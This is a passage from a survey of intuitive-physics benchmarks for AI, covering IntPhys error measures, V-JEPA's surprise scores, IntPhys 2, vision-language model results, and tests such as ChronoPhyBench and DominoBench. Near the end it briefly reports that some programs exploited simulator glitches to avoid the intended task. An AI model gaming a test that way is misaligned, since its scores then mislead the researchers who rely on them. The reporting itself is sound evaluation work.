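$$L_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_j P(\text{possible}_{ij}) < \sum_j P(\text{impossible}_{ij})\Big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and as 0 otherwise.

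The absolute error rate ignores the sets and compares every possible film with every impossible one. It is

$$L_A = 1 - \text{AUC}$$

where AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen possible film gets a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen impossible film. Guessing gives an error of 50% on both measures.

Here is one set with invented scores. They measure surprise, so a higher number means a less plausible film.

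| Film | Possible? | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 2→2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 1→2 | No | 0.45 |
| 2→1 | No | 0.60 |

The possible films' scores total 0.80 and the impossible films' total 1.05, so the set counts as correct and the relative error is 0. The absolute error compares each possible film with each impossible one, which makes four comparisons. The 1→1 film correctly scores below both impossible films. The 2→2 film scores below 2→1 but above 1→2, so one comparison in four is wrong and the absolute error is 25%.

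That mistake could arise because a scene with two objects is harder to predict, whatever happens in it. The absolute error rate is therefore a harder test. It is also closer to practical use, since a robot never sees a matching video of what should have happened.

### The first models and the human results

Riochet and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on the possible videos. Predicting pixels didn't work, especially for small objects on busy backgrounds, so the networks predicted simplified pictures that mark each area as background, screen or object. Each video's score was based on its least plausible moment.

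The network that did better on most measures predicted a third of a second ahead. When the violation was visible, its relative error was 9% for object permanence, 16% for shape constancy and 28% for continuity. When the violation was hidden, its error was 49% in all three blocks, no better than guessing, because the screen usually stayed up longer than the network could predict ahead. The paper states that predicting more than two seconds ahead helped with hidden violations, but it reports errors of 51% and 52% for that version.

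The researchers also recruited 540 people online. Each person rated 40 films from 1 to 6 for plausibility, knowing only that some showed impossible events. People missed many violations, and their error rate on hidden breaks in continuity was 47%, close to chance. (One sentence in the paper reports this result for visible objects, but the accompanying table gives 28% for those.) When two violations cancelled out behind the screen, people may have checked only that the number of objects was the same at the start and end.

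These adults surely know that hidden objects still exist, and probably made errors because they lost track of the objects or weren't watching closely. A high error rate on IntPhys can therefore come from limits of attention or memory, and this could be true of a machine as well.

Few researchers attempted the IntPhys challenge at first. At the end of 2023, Melnik and colleagues found only two proposed solutions, although other papers often cited IntPhys.

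### How V-JEPA's surprise works

Meta released V-JEPA in 2024. The model is trained on video clips with large areas hidden. It learns to predict the features of those areas, which are numerical summaries of what they contain, rather than their pixels.

V-JEPA uses three networks. The first encoder turns the visible parts of the clip into features. The second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, does the same for the complete clip. A predictor learns to use the first encoder's output to predict the second encoder's features for the hidden parts. Because the features are learned, they can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree. The main version of V-JEPA was trained without labels on about two million videos of activities, hand movements and tutorials, none of which came from IntPhys.

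Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, then used the trained model to predict the future. They gave it $C$ frames of a film as context, had it predict the features of the next $M$ frames, and measured how far the prediction was from the features of the real frames. The surprise at time $t$ is

$$S_t = \big\lVert\, p\big(f(V_{t:t+C})\big) - g\big(V_{t:t+C+M}\big) \,\big\rVert_1$$

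where $V$ is the film, $f$ and $g$ are the two encoders, $p$ is the predictor, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Only the features of the last $M$ frames count.

The window then slides along the video and the calculation repeats. On IntPhys, the window covered 16 frames, or about two seconds, and moved two frames at a time. For each starting point, the researchers tried several values of $C$ and kept the lowest surprise. This filters out spikes from events that are possible but unpredictable, such as a new object entering the scene.

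Garrido, in *Learning to understand intuitive physics from natural videos*, illustrates this with a ball that vanishes. As the window passes over the event, the surprise goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.8 and back to 0.1, an average of 0.35. Suppose the matching film, in which the ball reappears, gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, an average of 0.15. The impossible film has the higher average, so the model gets the pair right. The 0.35 would mean little without the second film, because a busy but ordinary scene might score as high.

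### Scores on three video tests

V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys's small public development set. It scored 66% on GRASP, a set of simulated videos covering ten principles, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. Garrido and colleagues ran 20 untrained networks with random settings to check whether the videos contained cues that a network could use without learning. The networks scored close to 50% on IntPhys but averaged 58% on GRASP's videos about support, so GRASP evidently contains such cues.

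Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, give IntPhys scores for a wider range of models.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned features | 98.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned features | 87.2 |
| Cosmos-4B | A compressed code for images | 85.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text | 55.8 |

The last two are vision-language models, which don't predict video. Garrido and colleagues showed each such model both films and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't choose in 10 to 15% of cases, for example answering that both films were plausible, and the researchers counted these as errors. Another model, Qwen2-VL, usually gave the two films nearly equal probabilities. All these language models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current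 ones would do.

Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success to predicting in a feature space that the model learns at the same time. The comparison with VideoMAEv2, which trains in a similar way but predicts pixels, supports this explanation. But Cosmos, which predicts a compressed code from a network built to reconstruct images, still reached 85%, so the important step may be avoiding raw pixels rather than learning the features and the prediction together. More training video doesn't explain the ranking either, because V-JEPA 2 had about ten times as many videos as V-JEPA and scored 11 points lower.

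V-JEPA's accuracy also depends on the principle being tested. A medium-sized version scored between 84% and 86% on each of the three IntPhys principles, averaged over five training runs. On GRASP it scored 98% on support and 75% on gravity, but did no better than untrained networks on solidity, collisions or changes of colour. The researchers suspect that collisions are too rare in the training videos, or too quick for the few frames per second the model receives.

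InfLevel's videos about gravity and solidity begin with a separate clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. The model can't retain that clip until the information is needed, so it fails because of limited memory, and the failure doesn't show whether it understands gravity.

### V-JEPA compared with people

Garrido and colleagues also submitted V-JEPA to the private IntPhys test. When scored by average surprise within matched sets, the largest version had an error rate below 0.3% on every principle, compared with 12.5% to 30% for people. This comparison is unfair to people because each person rated 40 films chosen at random, so the ratings compared within a set came mostly from different people, who may have used the scale differently.

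The absolute error rates are a fairer comparison. The researchers calculated them from the highest surprise in each video, because the average depends too much on how complicated the scene is. The table also includes the 2018 network that predicted a third of a second ahead.

| Absolute error, % | 2018 network | People | V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, visible | 33 | 18 | 8 |
| Permanence, hidden | 50 | 30 | 28 |
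| Shape, visible | 40 | 22 | 12 |
| Shape, hidden | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Continuity, visible | 40 | 28 | 8 |
| Continuity, hidden | 50 | 47 | 44 |

V-JEPA matched or beat people in every row. But when the violation was hidden, it was wrong in 28% to 44% of comparisons, even though it was almost perfect on the same films in matched sets. It can usually tell which of two nearly identical films is impossible, but it is much less reliable at judging a film by itself.

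### How much video and how large a model?

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA on each of its three sources of video separately. The model did best after training on tutorials about subjects such as cooking. It scored above chance after training on clips of people doing simple actions, but close to chance after training on clips of hand movements. The tutorial collection was also by far the largest, with about 15 years of footage, so the researchers tried smaller samples of it. With only 128 hours, the model still scored over 70% on every IntPhys principle.

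They kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the model went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. The result shows that the model doesn't need much variety, but not that it learns quickly.

Larger models did better, but one with 115 million parameters, small by current standards, still scored over 85%. The choice of what to hide during training had little effect on IntPhys scores. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered them by about 5 points, compared with about 20 points on action-recognition tests. Also hiding the end of each clip, which makes the task closer to predicting the future, lowered IntPhys scores slightly.

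### The claim that nothing was built in

According to the core knowledge hypothesis in psychology, people are born with specialised systems for reasoning about objects, space and number, or develop them very early. Some AI researchers have inferred that programmers must build similar knowledge into machines. Garrido and colleagues conclude from V-JEPA's results that understanding intuitive physics "does not require hardwired core knowledge". Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told Quanta Magazine that he found it compelling that such knowledge can be learned at all without innate assumptions.

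The evidence supports this for machines and for the principles that V-JEPA handles well. It doesn't show that infants learn the same way, because the model was trained on the same five days of video 2,000 times, and children don't see that kind of repetition.

Attempts to train V-JEPA on what children see have gone less well. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a version on recordings from head cameras worn by young children. It scored only in the mid-50s on IntPhys, by measures limited to the time or place of the violation. But it processed about a hundredth as many clips as Meta's version, so the shortage of training may matter more than the kind of video. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained on similar recordings and got chance-level results on the harder IntPhys 2, where models trained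 on far more video did little better. They suggest a learner may also need to act and see the consequences, a possibility Garrido and colleagues also raise to explain the poor scores on collisions.

V-JEPA doesn't seem to learn a physics engine. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of V-JEPA 2 to separate possible from impossible IntPhys films. The classifiers were close to chance in the early layers, but their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. The direction of an object's motion became readable at the same depth, but the network encoded it almost independently of whether a film was possible. A physics engine would compute direction once and also use it to judge whether the film was possible. This counts against the model running something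 like the simulation Battaglia and colleagues proposed for people, though it may still make good predictions by other means.

### Flipped and reversed films

An object that vanishes or teleports breaks the laws of physics, but it also moves in a way that objects in ordinary videos don't, so V-JEPA might be reacting only to the unusual motion. To separate the two explanations, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, flipped videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, turned them upside down, or played them backwards. None of these changes alters the overall statistics of motion. A mirrored video is still physically possible, but in an upside-down one a dropped ball falls upwards, and in a reversed one a ball that had rolled to a stop starts moving by itself.

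| Change to the film | Are the physics still possible? | V-JEPA surprised on GRASP? | V-JEPA surprised on IntPhys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Upside-down flip | Not if gravity or momentum is involved | Yes | No |
| Time reversal | Not if gravity or momentum is involved | Yes | No |

The GRASP results are what one would expect from a model that has learned about gravity and inertia, but the IntPhys results are the opposite. Hu and colleagues conclude that earlier claims about learning physics just by watching were too strong.

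Both films in an IntPhys pair have the same orientation, so a reaction to mirroring can't explain V-JEPA's 98% score. A reaction to unusual motion is a plausible explanation for the visible violations, where even the 2018 network did fairly well. It is less convincing for the hidden ones. When the screen drops to reveal one object instead of two, nothing has moved strangely in view, yet V-JEPA was almost always right about these films in matched sets.

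On IntPhys, V-JEPA's prediction error rose when the videos were mirrored, even though mirroring leaves the physics intact. This weakens the assumption that higher surprise means a violation of physics. The rise is especially odd because Garrido and colleagues' training procedure mirrors clips at random, so a model trained that way has seen many mirrored scenes.

The lack of surprise at reversed IntPhys films is weaker evidence against the model. Many of these films may look normal backwards, since a screen that rises and falls in front of a motionless object does the same in reverse. *Temporal Reversal Asymmetry*, a short paper on 380 physics simulations, found that V-JEPA 2's prediction error differed between forward and reversed films when objects visibly lost energy throughout. The difference approached zero for motion that looks the same both ways.

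Meta's researchers don't appear to have replied to the flip test. Hu and colleagues presented it as a conference poster in May 2026, and the published abstract doesn't give the size of the effects. The team is still extending the test to other models and to people, whose reactions to the same films would be a useful check.

### What else changes the prediction error

A more detailed experiment points to the same weakness in V-JEPA 2. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping at platform height or continuing to fall. The ball should stop on the platform and fall through the gap, so the other two combinations are physically impossible.

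On average, the model's prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not anything held it up. The model therefore ranked the films correctly over the gap and wrongly on the platform. A constant preference of this kind would cancel out in an IntPhys set, but not if someone uses V-JEPA 2 as an alarm that goes off whenever the error passes a fixed level. Hristov and colleagues set such a level using separate films, and the alarm went off for about 69% of the possible events, including every ball that came to rest normally on the platform.

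The usual method averages prediction error over the whole scene, but Xu and Cai also measured it only at the place and time of the violation. In one IntPhys example, three of their four models had a lower error there in the impossible video than in the possible one. Xu and Cai suggest that the possible video may have contained a moving object that the impossible one lacked, and a moving object is harder to predict than an empty background.

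They then compared the two methods on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a similar collection, using an early version of the model trained on children's recordings. The methods disagreed on 43 pairs. In 24 of these, only the local measurement identified the impossible film, because errors elsewhere outweighed the error from the impossible event. In the other 19, the model got the pair right only because of errors in parts where nothing impossible happened.

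## IntPhys 2: the same test in realistic scenes

By early 2025, V-JEPA had nearly reached the maximum score on the first IntPhys, which left little room to measure further progress. In June, Bordes and colleagues at Meta, including several of the researchers behind that score, released a harder version. IntPhys 2 still tests whether a viewer can tell if an event in a video is possible, but the scenes look realistic and objects stay out of sight for longer. People got almost everything right, while the best models barely beat guessing. It is hard to tell whether the models lack physical knowledge or failed to detect or retain what the video showed.

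### What is new in the films

Bordes and colleagues used Unreal Engine to make 1,416 films of about ten seconds each, arranged in matched sets of four as in the first IntPhys. The films test four principles. Permanence and continuity carry over from the earlier test. Immutability extends the earlier rule that an object keeps its shape, requiring it to keep its surface texture too. Solidity is new, and means that one object can't pass through another.

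Every scene includes an occlusion, a period when part of the scene is hidden from view. The first IntPhys used a plain screen, which Bordes and colleagues think was so artificial that it lowered people's scores. In more than half of the new films, the camera moves. It may point into a box, turn away and turn back, or pass behind a wall and return. In the other films, the camera stays still and something blocks the view, such as a rotating cup, a hot-air balloon or a rising sheet of fabric. The occlusions also tend to last longer than in earlier video tests, so a system has to retain more information.

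| Part | Films | Contents | Answers public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug set | 60 | Five simple scenes with a fixed camera, each filmed three times | Yes |
| Main set | 1,012 | Easy, medium and hard scenes, from bright shapes on a tiled floor to suitcases in cluttered surroundings | Yes |
| Held-out set | 344 | Hard scenes with a moving camera | No |

The held-out set checks for contamination, which happens when test items and their answers end up in a model's training data. A model that had learned the main set's answers this way would probably do much worse on the held-out films. Bordes and colleagues also kept the collection small on purpose, because thousands of near-copies of the same scenes would have added little variety and made it easier for a model to fit the test.

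### A ball, a brick and four films

In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the films have a brick in the way and two don't.

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

The motion is impossible if the ball rolls straight through the solid brick or changes course with nothing in its path to deflect it.

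As in the first IntPhys, the videos are matched so that a model can't do well by reacting to simple cues. A model that rates every change of course as surprising gets the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, so it scores 50%. To do better, it has to relate the ball's path to what was lying in it, possibly after the ball or the brick has gone out of view.

### The scores in June 2025

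The table gives the percentage correct, from Bordes and colleagues, with the same models' scores on the first IntPhys.

| Player | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | First IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
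| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.3 | 49.1 | – |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only models that predict video had large drops. V-JEPA lost 45 points, Cosmos lost 36 and V-JEPA 2 lost 30. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than one point, because it was already close to chance on the first test. The longer occlusions and moving cameras therefore can't be the main cause of its low score.

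People went the other way, having missed many of the hidden violations on the first IntPhys.

V-JEPA 2's held-out score works out to 97 correct pairs out of 172, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Its main-set score, 291 pairs out of 506, is less likely to be luck. So the model probably does slightly better than guessing.

### How even was the comparison?

People and models took rather different tests. Before the test, each person watched ten films and learned that everything in them was physically plausible, so they knew what plausible events looked like in this simulator. They then rated up to 96 films from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each film, and the majority view determined the verdict.

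A majority vote hides individual mistakes. If each person is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

This comes to 96.4% when $p$ is about 89%, and to the held-out figure of 92.4% when $p$ is about 83%. If people tend to misjudge the same films, individual accuracy would be closer to the majority's. Each person also saw all four films of a scene, mixed in with others, and could notice that the ball had behaved differently in an earlier one. People's improvement since the first IntPhys may therefore come as much from the new procedure as from the more natural occlusions.

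The models also had an advantage, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best main-set result. Random guessing on 506 pairs gives a score that typically varies by about 2.2 points from run to run, so the best of twelve independent runs would average nearly 54%, which is what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored. The held-out scores don't have this problem because they come from a single run.

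The video-prediction models also had an easier task, since they only had to pick the impossible film from a pair, while people and vision-language models judged each film alone. When Bordes and colleagues made the prediction models judge single films too, the models' scores moved even closer to chance.

Vision-language models got no introductory films, because the 2025 models couldn't process ten videos at once. They saw a sample of frames from each film. Gemini's software reads one frame per second, so the researchers stretched the films to supply up to 120 frames and told the model to ignore the playback speed. Most models did worse with more frames. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked to answer "yes" or "no" than when asked to answer 1 or 0, and Qwen2.5-VL couldn't follow the 1-or-0 instruction. The debug set contains three versions of each film, which differ only in details people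 would hardly notice, such as drifting clouds and compression errors, yet some models got one version right and another wrong.

All this makes the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it is far from enough to explain it. A single person who is right 89% of the time would still score more than 30 percentage points above every model.

### Missing physics, short memory or weak perception?

If a model shows no increase in surprise when a ball vanishes, it may not predict that objects persist, or it may have failed to detect the ball or keep it in memory.

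Bordes and colleagues point to memory as one notable cause. V-JEPA did best with 16 frames at a time, which is less than three seconds at six frames per second. They say most IntPhys 2 films are impossible to solve with such a short view. A longer view didn't solve the problem, though. V-JEPA 2 did best with 48 frames, or eight seconds of a ten-second film, and scored 57.5% with that setting.

In one debug scene, Bordes and colleagues gave V-JEPA widely spaced frames, so that its input reached back almost 200 frames. Its surprise rose when the ball rolled in and gathered speed. When the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the impossible films than in the possible ones. They infer that the model could in principle have retained information about the ball, but that using frames from so far back was too difficult. That may be right, but the result would look the same if the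 model had retained the information and didn't predict the ball's return. Hiding the ball for less time, with the rest of the scene unchanged, would help to separate these explanations, because the model should then improve if the problem is memory.

The best evidence of weak perception comes from Cosmos, because researchers can turn its compressed code back into pictures and see which details it kept. In one film, the ball faded from these pictures while it was still visible in the original. This is only one film, and the ball faded less at a higher frame rate, but a model can't predict that the ball will reappear if its code no longer contains the ball.

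Visual clutter doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for the other prediction models. On the easy films, with bright shapes and plain surroundings, V-JEPA scored 52% and V-JEPA 2 scored 54%. Moving cameras don't explain the low scores either, since both models did better with them than with fixed ones. V-JEPA 2 reached 75% on continuity with a moving camera, or 51 pairs out of 68. That is well above chance, even for the best of a dozen runs, but it may reflect something unusual about those scenes.

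The method for measuring surprise had changed slightly since the first IntPhys, so Bordes and colleagues also tried the old one. V-JEPA scored 53.0% with the old method and 53.8% with the new one, so the change in method did not cause the drop.

In 2026, several groups looked for physical knowledge inside the models by training classifiers on their internal features. Hristov and colleagues applied the simplest kind of classifier to V-JEPA 2's features, and it distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 films with 58% accuracy. The same kind of classifier was 98% accurate at identifying which of four versions of a film it was given, the original or one with altered colours or brightness. A scene's appearance is therefore much easier to recover from the model's features than its physical plausibility. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% for a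 wider range of video models, all well below what the same method achieved on the first IntPhys.

A more flexible classifier may find more information in a model's features. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a simple classifier scored 41% with V-JEPA 2's features, while one that could relate different moments of the film scored 78%. Shuffling the frames cut the second score by 24 points, so the order of events mattered. Some scores in the same experiment fall below 20%, which suggests that guessing earns less than 50% on this scale, so these figures aren't comparable with the others. A classifier trained on labelled IntPhys 2 films may also learn patterns specific to this test. Still, V-JEPA 2 may hold more relevant information than its prediction error reveals.

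None of these experiments isolates the effect of missing physical knowledge. Short memory probably explains part of V-JEPA's drop, and poor perception probably explains part of Cosmos's. It is unknown how much of the drops would remain if both problems were fixed.

### Answering without looking

Vision-language models can also fail by relying on what usually happens instead of what the film shows. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested InternVL2.5-8B, an open model from 2024, on the main set. The model classified almost every film as possible, so it was correct on about 93% of the possible films and 7% of the impossible ones. Its overall score was 50.2%, close to what random guessing would give.

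Zhao and colleagues then trained the model on 660 pairs of videos, each with one normal event and one that defied expectations. Afterwards it correctly judged 45% of the possible films and 57% of the impossible ones. The bias had mostly gone, but overall accuracy had only risen to 51.1%, so removing most of the bias didn't reveal a good understanding of the films.

Their own test videos give a better idea of what goes wrong. When an event was impossible, the untrained model correctly described what had happened only 7% of the time, so it usually failed before any physical reasoning could begin. Poor visual perception may not fully explain this, since another model, VideoLLaMA3, missed the gap between a ball and some dominoes when given the video but reported it correctly when asked about a single frame.

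Meta released a second test, MVPBench, with IntPhys 2 to block shortcuts of this kind. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) explains that each multiple-choice question comes with two nearly identical videos that have opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that relies on the question alone will give the same answer twice and score zero. With two options per question, random guessing would earn 25%. Under the same rule, InternVL's 50.2% on IntPhys 2 would fall to at most 7%, since every pair includes an impossible film.

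The rule works less well against visual shortcuts. Meta took the MVPBench videos from existing collections and paired them automatically, so the two videos in a pair may differ in an irrelevant detail that reveals the answer. A game engine allows much tighter control over such differences.

Tests without such pairs can be very easy to answer without watching the video. In *ChronoPhyBench*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about physical events in real footage, first with the video and then without it. In a further condition, they kept the video but added false statements to the text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

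| Model | With the video | Without the video | Text contradicts the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.4 | 93.9 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93.6 | 90.0 | 48.6 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that leading closed models often bypass the video entirely. The middle column shows that a score of 98% on these questions is almost no evidence of visual understanding. But a model that can answer without the video may still use it when it is available. GPT-5.4 apparently did, since false text lowered its score by less than five points. Their conclusion fits the smaller Qwen model much better.

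The other two tasks in ChronoPhyBench are harder to solve from text. GPT-5.4 picked the correct next frame of a video from six candidates 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, with 70.5%. Putting four later frames in order was harder still, and the best model, Seed 1.8, did so correctly 46.5% of the time. In one typical mistake, a model chose the right physical effect at the wrong moment. Shown a hairdryer pointed at some paper, it picked a frame in which the paper had already blown far away, instead of the correct frame, in which the paper was starting to flutter.

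The text in IntPhys 2 provides no clue to the answer, because the question is the same for every film and half the films show impossible events. A model that relies on expectations will tend to answer "possible", so separate scores for possible and impossible films are more informative than the total.

### Scores published in 2026

The models that Bordes and colleagues tested are well out of date, and few newer systems have published results. In *PhiZero*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 56.3% on the main set, the highest score in their comparison, which leaves out V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. Their system learns a compact code for the changes in a scene and picks the film in each pair whose changes it rates as more probable. VideoLLaMA3 reached 52.3% after the same training that Zhao and colleagues gave InternVL.

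None of the leading general models released in 2026 appears to have a published IntPhys 2 score. Meta's *Leaderboard* is the only way to get a score on the held-out test set, because Meta keeps the answers private and grades submissions itself.

Results on ChronoPhyBench, where models pick the next frame from six options, suggest that newer models might do better on IntPhys 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best vision-language model on IntPhys 2 in 2025, picked correctly 38% of the time on ChronoPhyBench, and GPT-5.5 nearly doubled that. This is only weak evidence, because picking the next frame is a different task from noticing that a hidden object has vanished. The gap of about 40 points between people and machines on IntPhys 2 was measured on models from mid-2025 and earlier, and may be much smaller today.

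## How the tests compare and whether scores carry over to the real world

The tests all use simulated objects but differ in almost everything else. The table compares what each test gives a system, what the system has to do, and whether people's results are comparable.

| Test | What the system receives | What it does | What may change between training and test | Score | Did people take the same test? |
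|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | Picture | Places one or two balls | Positions and sizes, or the whole design | AUCCESS over 100 attempts | Partly: one-ball puzzles, ten attempts |
| Virtual Tools | Picture, or exact positions for the SSUP model | Picks a tool and places it | Most levels need a new idea | Levels solved and attempts used | Yes, with a time limit instead of an attempt limit |
| OGRE | Picture | Acts on the scene | Strategy, or kinds of object | Efficiency on new tasks | No published results |
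| Phy-Q | Screenshot, or a list of outlines | Fires birds from a slingshot | Details, or the layout within a scenario | Pass rate relative to people's | Yes, with up to five attempts |
| DeepPHY | Pictures, mostly with labels | Chooses actions, mostly from menus | No training on the games | Share of puzzles or games won | Three of the six games, with two to five players |
| Interphyre | Coordinates as text | Places a ball, with or without experiments | Positions, or the level | Share of puzzles solved | None reported |
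| IntPhys | Film | Rates how plausible it is | Training films show only possible events | Errors within matched sets and across all films | Yes |
| IntPhys 2 | Realistic film | Rates how plausible it is | No training films | Share judged correctly | Yes, after ten introductory films |

The physical events differ too. Melnik and colleagues list collisions and falling as the concepts behind PHYRE, Virtual Tools and Phy-Q, and occlusion as the only one behind IntPhys. A PHYRE agent has to find an action, but it never has to remember a hidden object because the opening picture shows them all. IntPhys tests that memory and doesn't require finding an action. A high score on PHYRE is therefore little reason to expect a high score on IntPhys, or the reverse.

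Scores may not carry over even between tests that look alike. A model that misreads PHYRE's pictures may still do well on Interphyre's text versions of similar puzzles.

### The same system on different tests

The most direct check is to run one system on both an acting test and a judging test. The region proposal interaction network by Qi and colleagues comes close, although a separate copy was trained for each test. It had an AUCCESS score of 85.2 on familiar PHYRE templates, near the record. Other researchers tried the same design on Physion, where a system watches the first second and a half of a film and predicts whether two marked objects will touch. According to Melnik and colleagues, it was right 63% of the time, while people scored between 65% and 90% depending on the kind of event. AUCCESS isn't a percentage of correct answers, so the two scores can't be compared directly, but the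 design was among the best on PHYRE and fell short of people on Physion.

General models can take several tests without retraining. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Interphyre's 50 Catapult variants when it had to give a single placement. It is also one of the 30 models tested in *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026). *DominoBench* shows a model a still picture of a contraption built from parts such as ramps, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes, with several people standing or lying in its way. The model has to predict who will die when one of these people pushes a ball.

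The 854 pictures come in pairs that differ in one measurement, which decides whether one person lives. In one pair, a small ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw whose spikes hang over person C. If the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes hit C. If it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip.

The table gives percentages for the full set. The second column counts a pair as correct only if the model gets every person's fate right in both pictures. A model that gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair gets 50% in the first column and 0% in the second. For the last column, the model also received the calculation that decides the outcome, but not its result.

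| Model | Right about the deciding person | Both pictures fully right | Right about the deciding person, given the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75 | 40 | 81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 39 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 16 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 | 13 | 88 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 53 | 5 | 78 |

Astra was thus one of the two best predictors here but still failed every single-shot catapult puzzle. The tasks differ: in DominoBench the model predicts what a given arrangement will do, while in Interphyre it has to find three numbers that produce a particular result. A coin flip would identify the deciding person in DominoBench half the time, but random placement almost never solves an Interphyre puzzle.

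Ferrara also tested where the predictions go wrong. On a smaller set of 124 pictures, pointing to the deciding step raised Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the deciding person only from 59% to 65%. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates changed the scores of three Claude models by at most six points, so misreading the picture can't explain most of their errors. The written-out calculation helped much more. Ferrara concludes that the models fail because they don't work out the deciding number by themselves.

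That fits the data, but the calculation also supplied information that a still picture doesn't show, such as the ball's speed on arrival. Without the calculation, a model had to estimate this information from the rules. The two GPT-6 models scored only five or six points higher with the calculation, perhaps because they were already doing much of it themselves.

The scores' meaning for intuitive physics is less clear. Ferrara didn't measure human accuracy, and people might also miss a difference of a quarter of a square, just as they misjudged Battaglia and colleagues' delicately balanced tower. Four Claude models were right 85% to 90% of the time about the people whose fate didn't depend on the small change, so they may predict everyday physics reasonably well but lack the precision needed for the hard cases.

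### The case for physics games

A simulator determines the right answer, and PHYRE's puzzles are deterministic, so repeating an action always gives the same result. Real events can vary between repeats. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical set-ups twice under identical conditions. On average, the areas where something moved in the two takes overlapped by only 68%.

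Simulation also lets a researcher change one thing without changing anything else. With real objects, it would be hard to make a counterweight slightly wider without disturbing the dominoes.

New test items are quick to generate. One computer built the full DominoBench set in less than eleven hours, and the generator can make more. Filming as many real contraptions would take far longer, and someone would have to reset the dominoes after each take.

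People can play the same games, often in a web browser, so researchers can compare their play with AI's in detail, as in Virtual Tools. Psychologists are also interested in how people play, and *Using games to understand the mind* (Allen, Brändle and colleagues, 2024) discusses games as a research tool in psychology.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious complaint is that game physics is too simple. Most of these tests use rigid objects and leave out liquids and cloth. They also make hidden properties easy to guess. In PHYRE, for example, bigger balls are heavier, so an agent can judge weight from a single picture. In a real kitchen, a person may have to push a box to learn whether it is full. Melnik and colleagues survey sixteen tests and single out only ComPhy, along with a successor to Physion, as explicitly requiring a system to infer such properties from how objects interact.

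Melnik and colleagues reply that visual difficulty is largely separate from the difficulty of the physics, and that a leading system can fail even on a very plain scene. Failure on a simple game is therefore informative, provided the interface didn't cause it. Success is less informative because current tests may make it unrealistically easy to pick out the objects in a scene, as Melnik and colleagues themselves suspect.

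Another objection is that a system may learn the engine's quirks. Melnik and colleagues report that some programs have exploited glitches in a simulator to avoid the intended task. In DominoBench, the invisible box that registered a hit on a person was slightly larger than the drawn figure, so some people were counted as dead although nothing on the screen touched them. Ferrara removed 73 of the original 500 pairs for this reason. Ferrara also reran every scene with finer time steps, 10% more and less friction, and slightly bouncier objects, and rejected any scene in which these changes altered who died.

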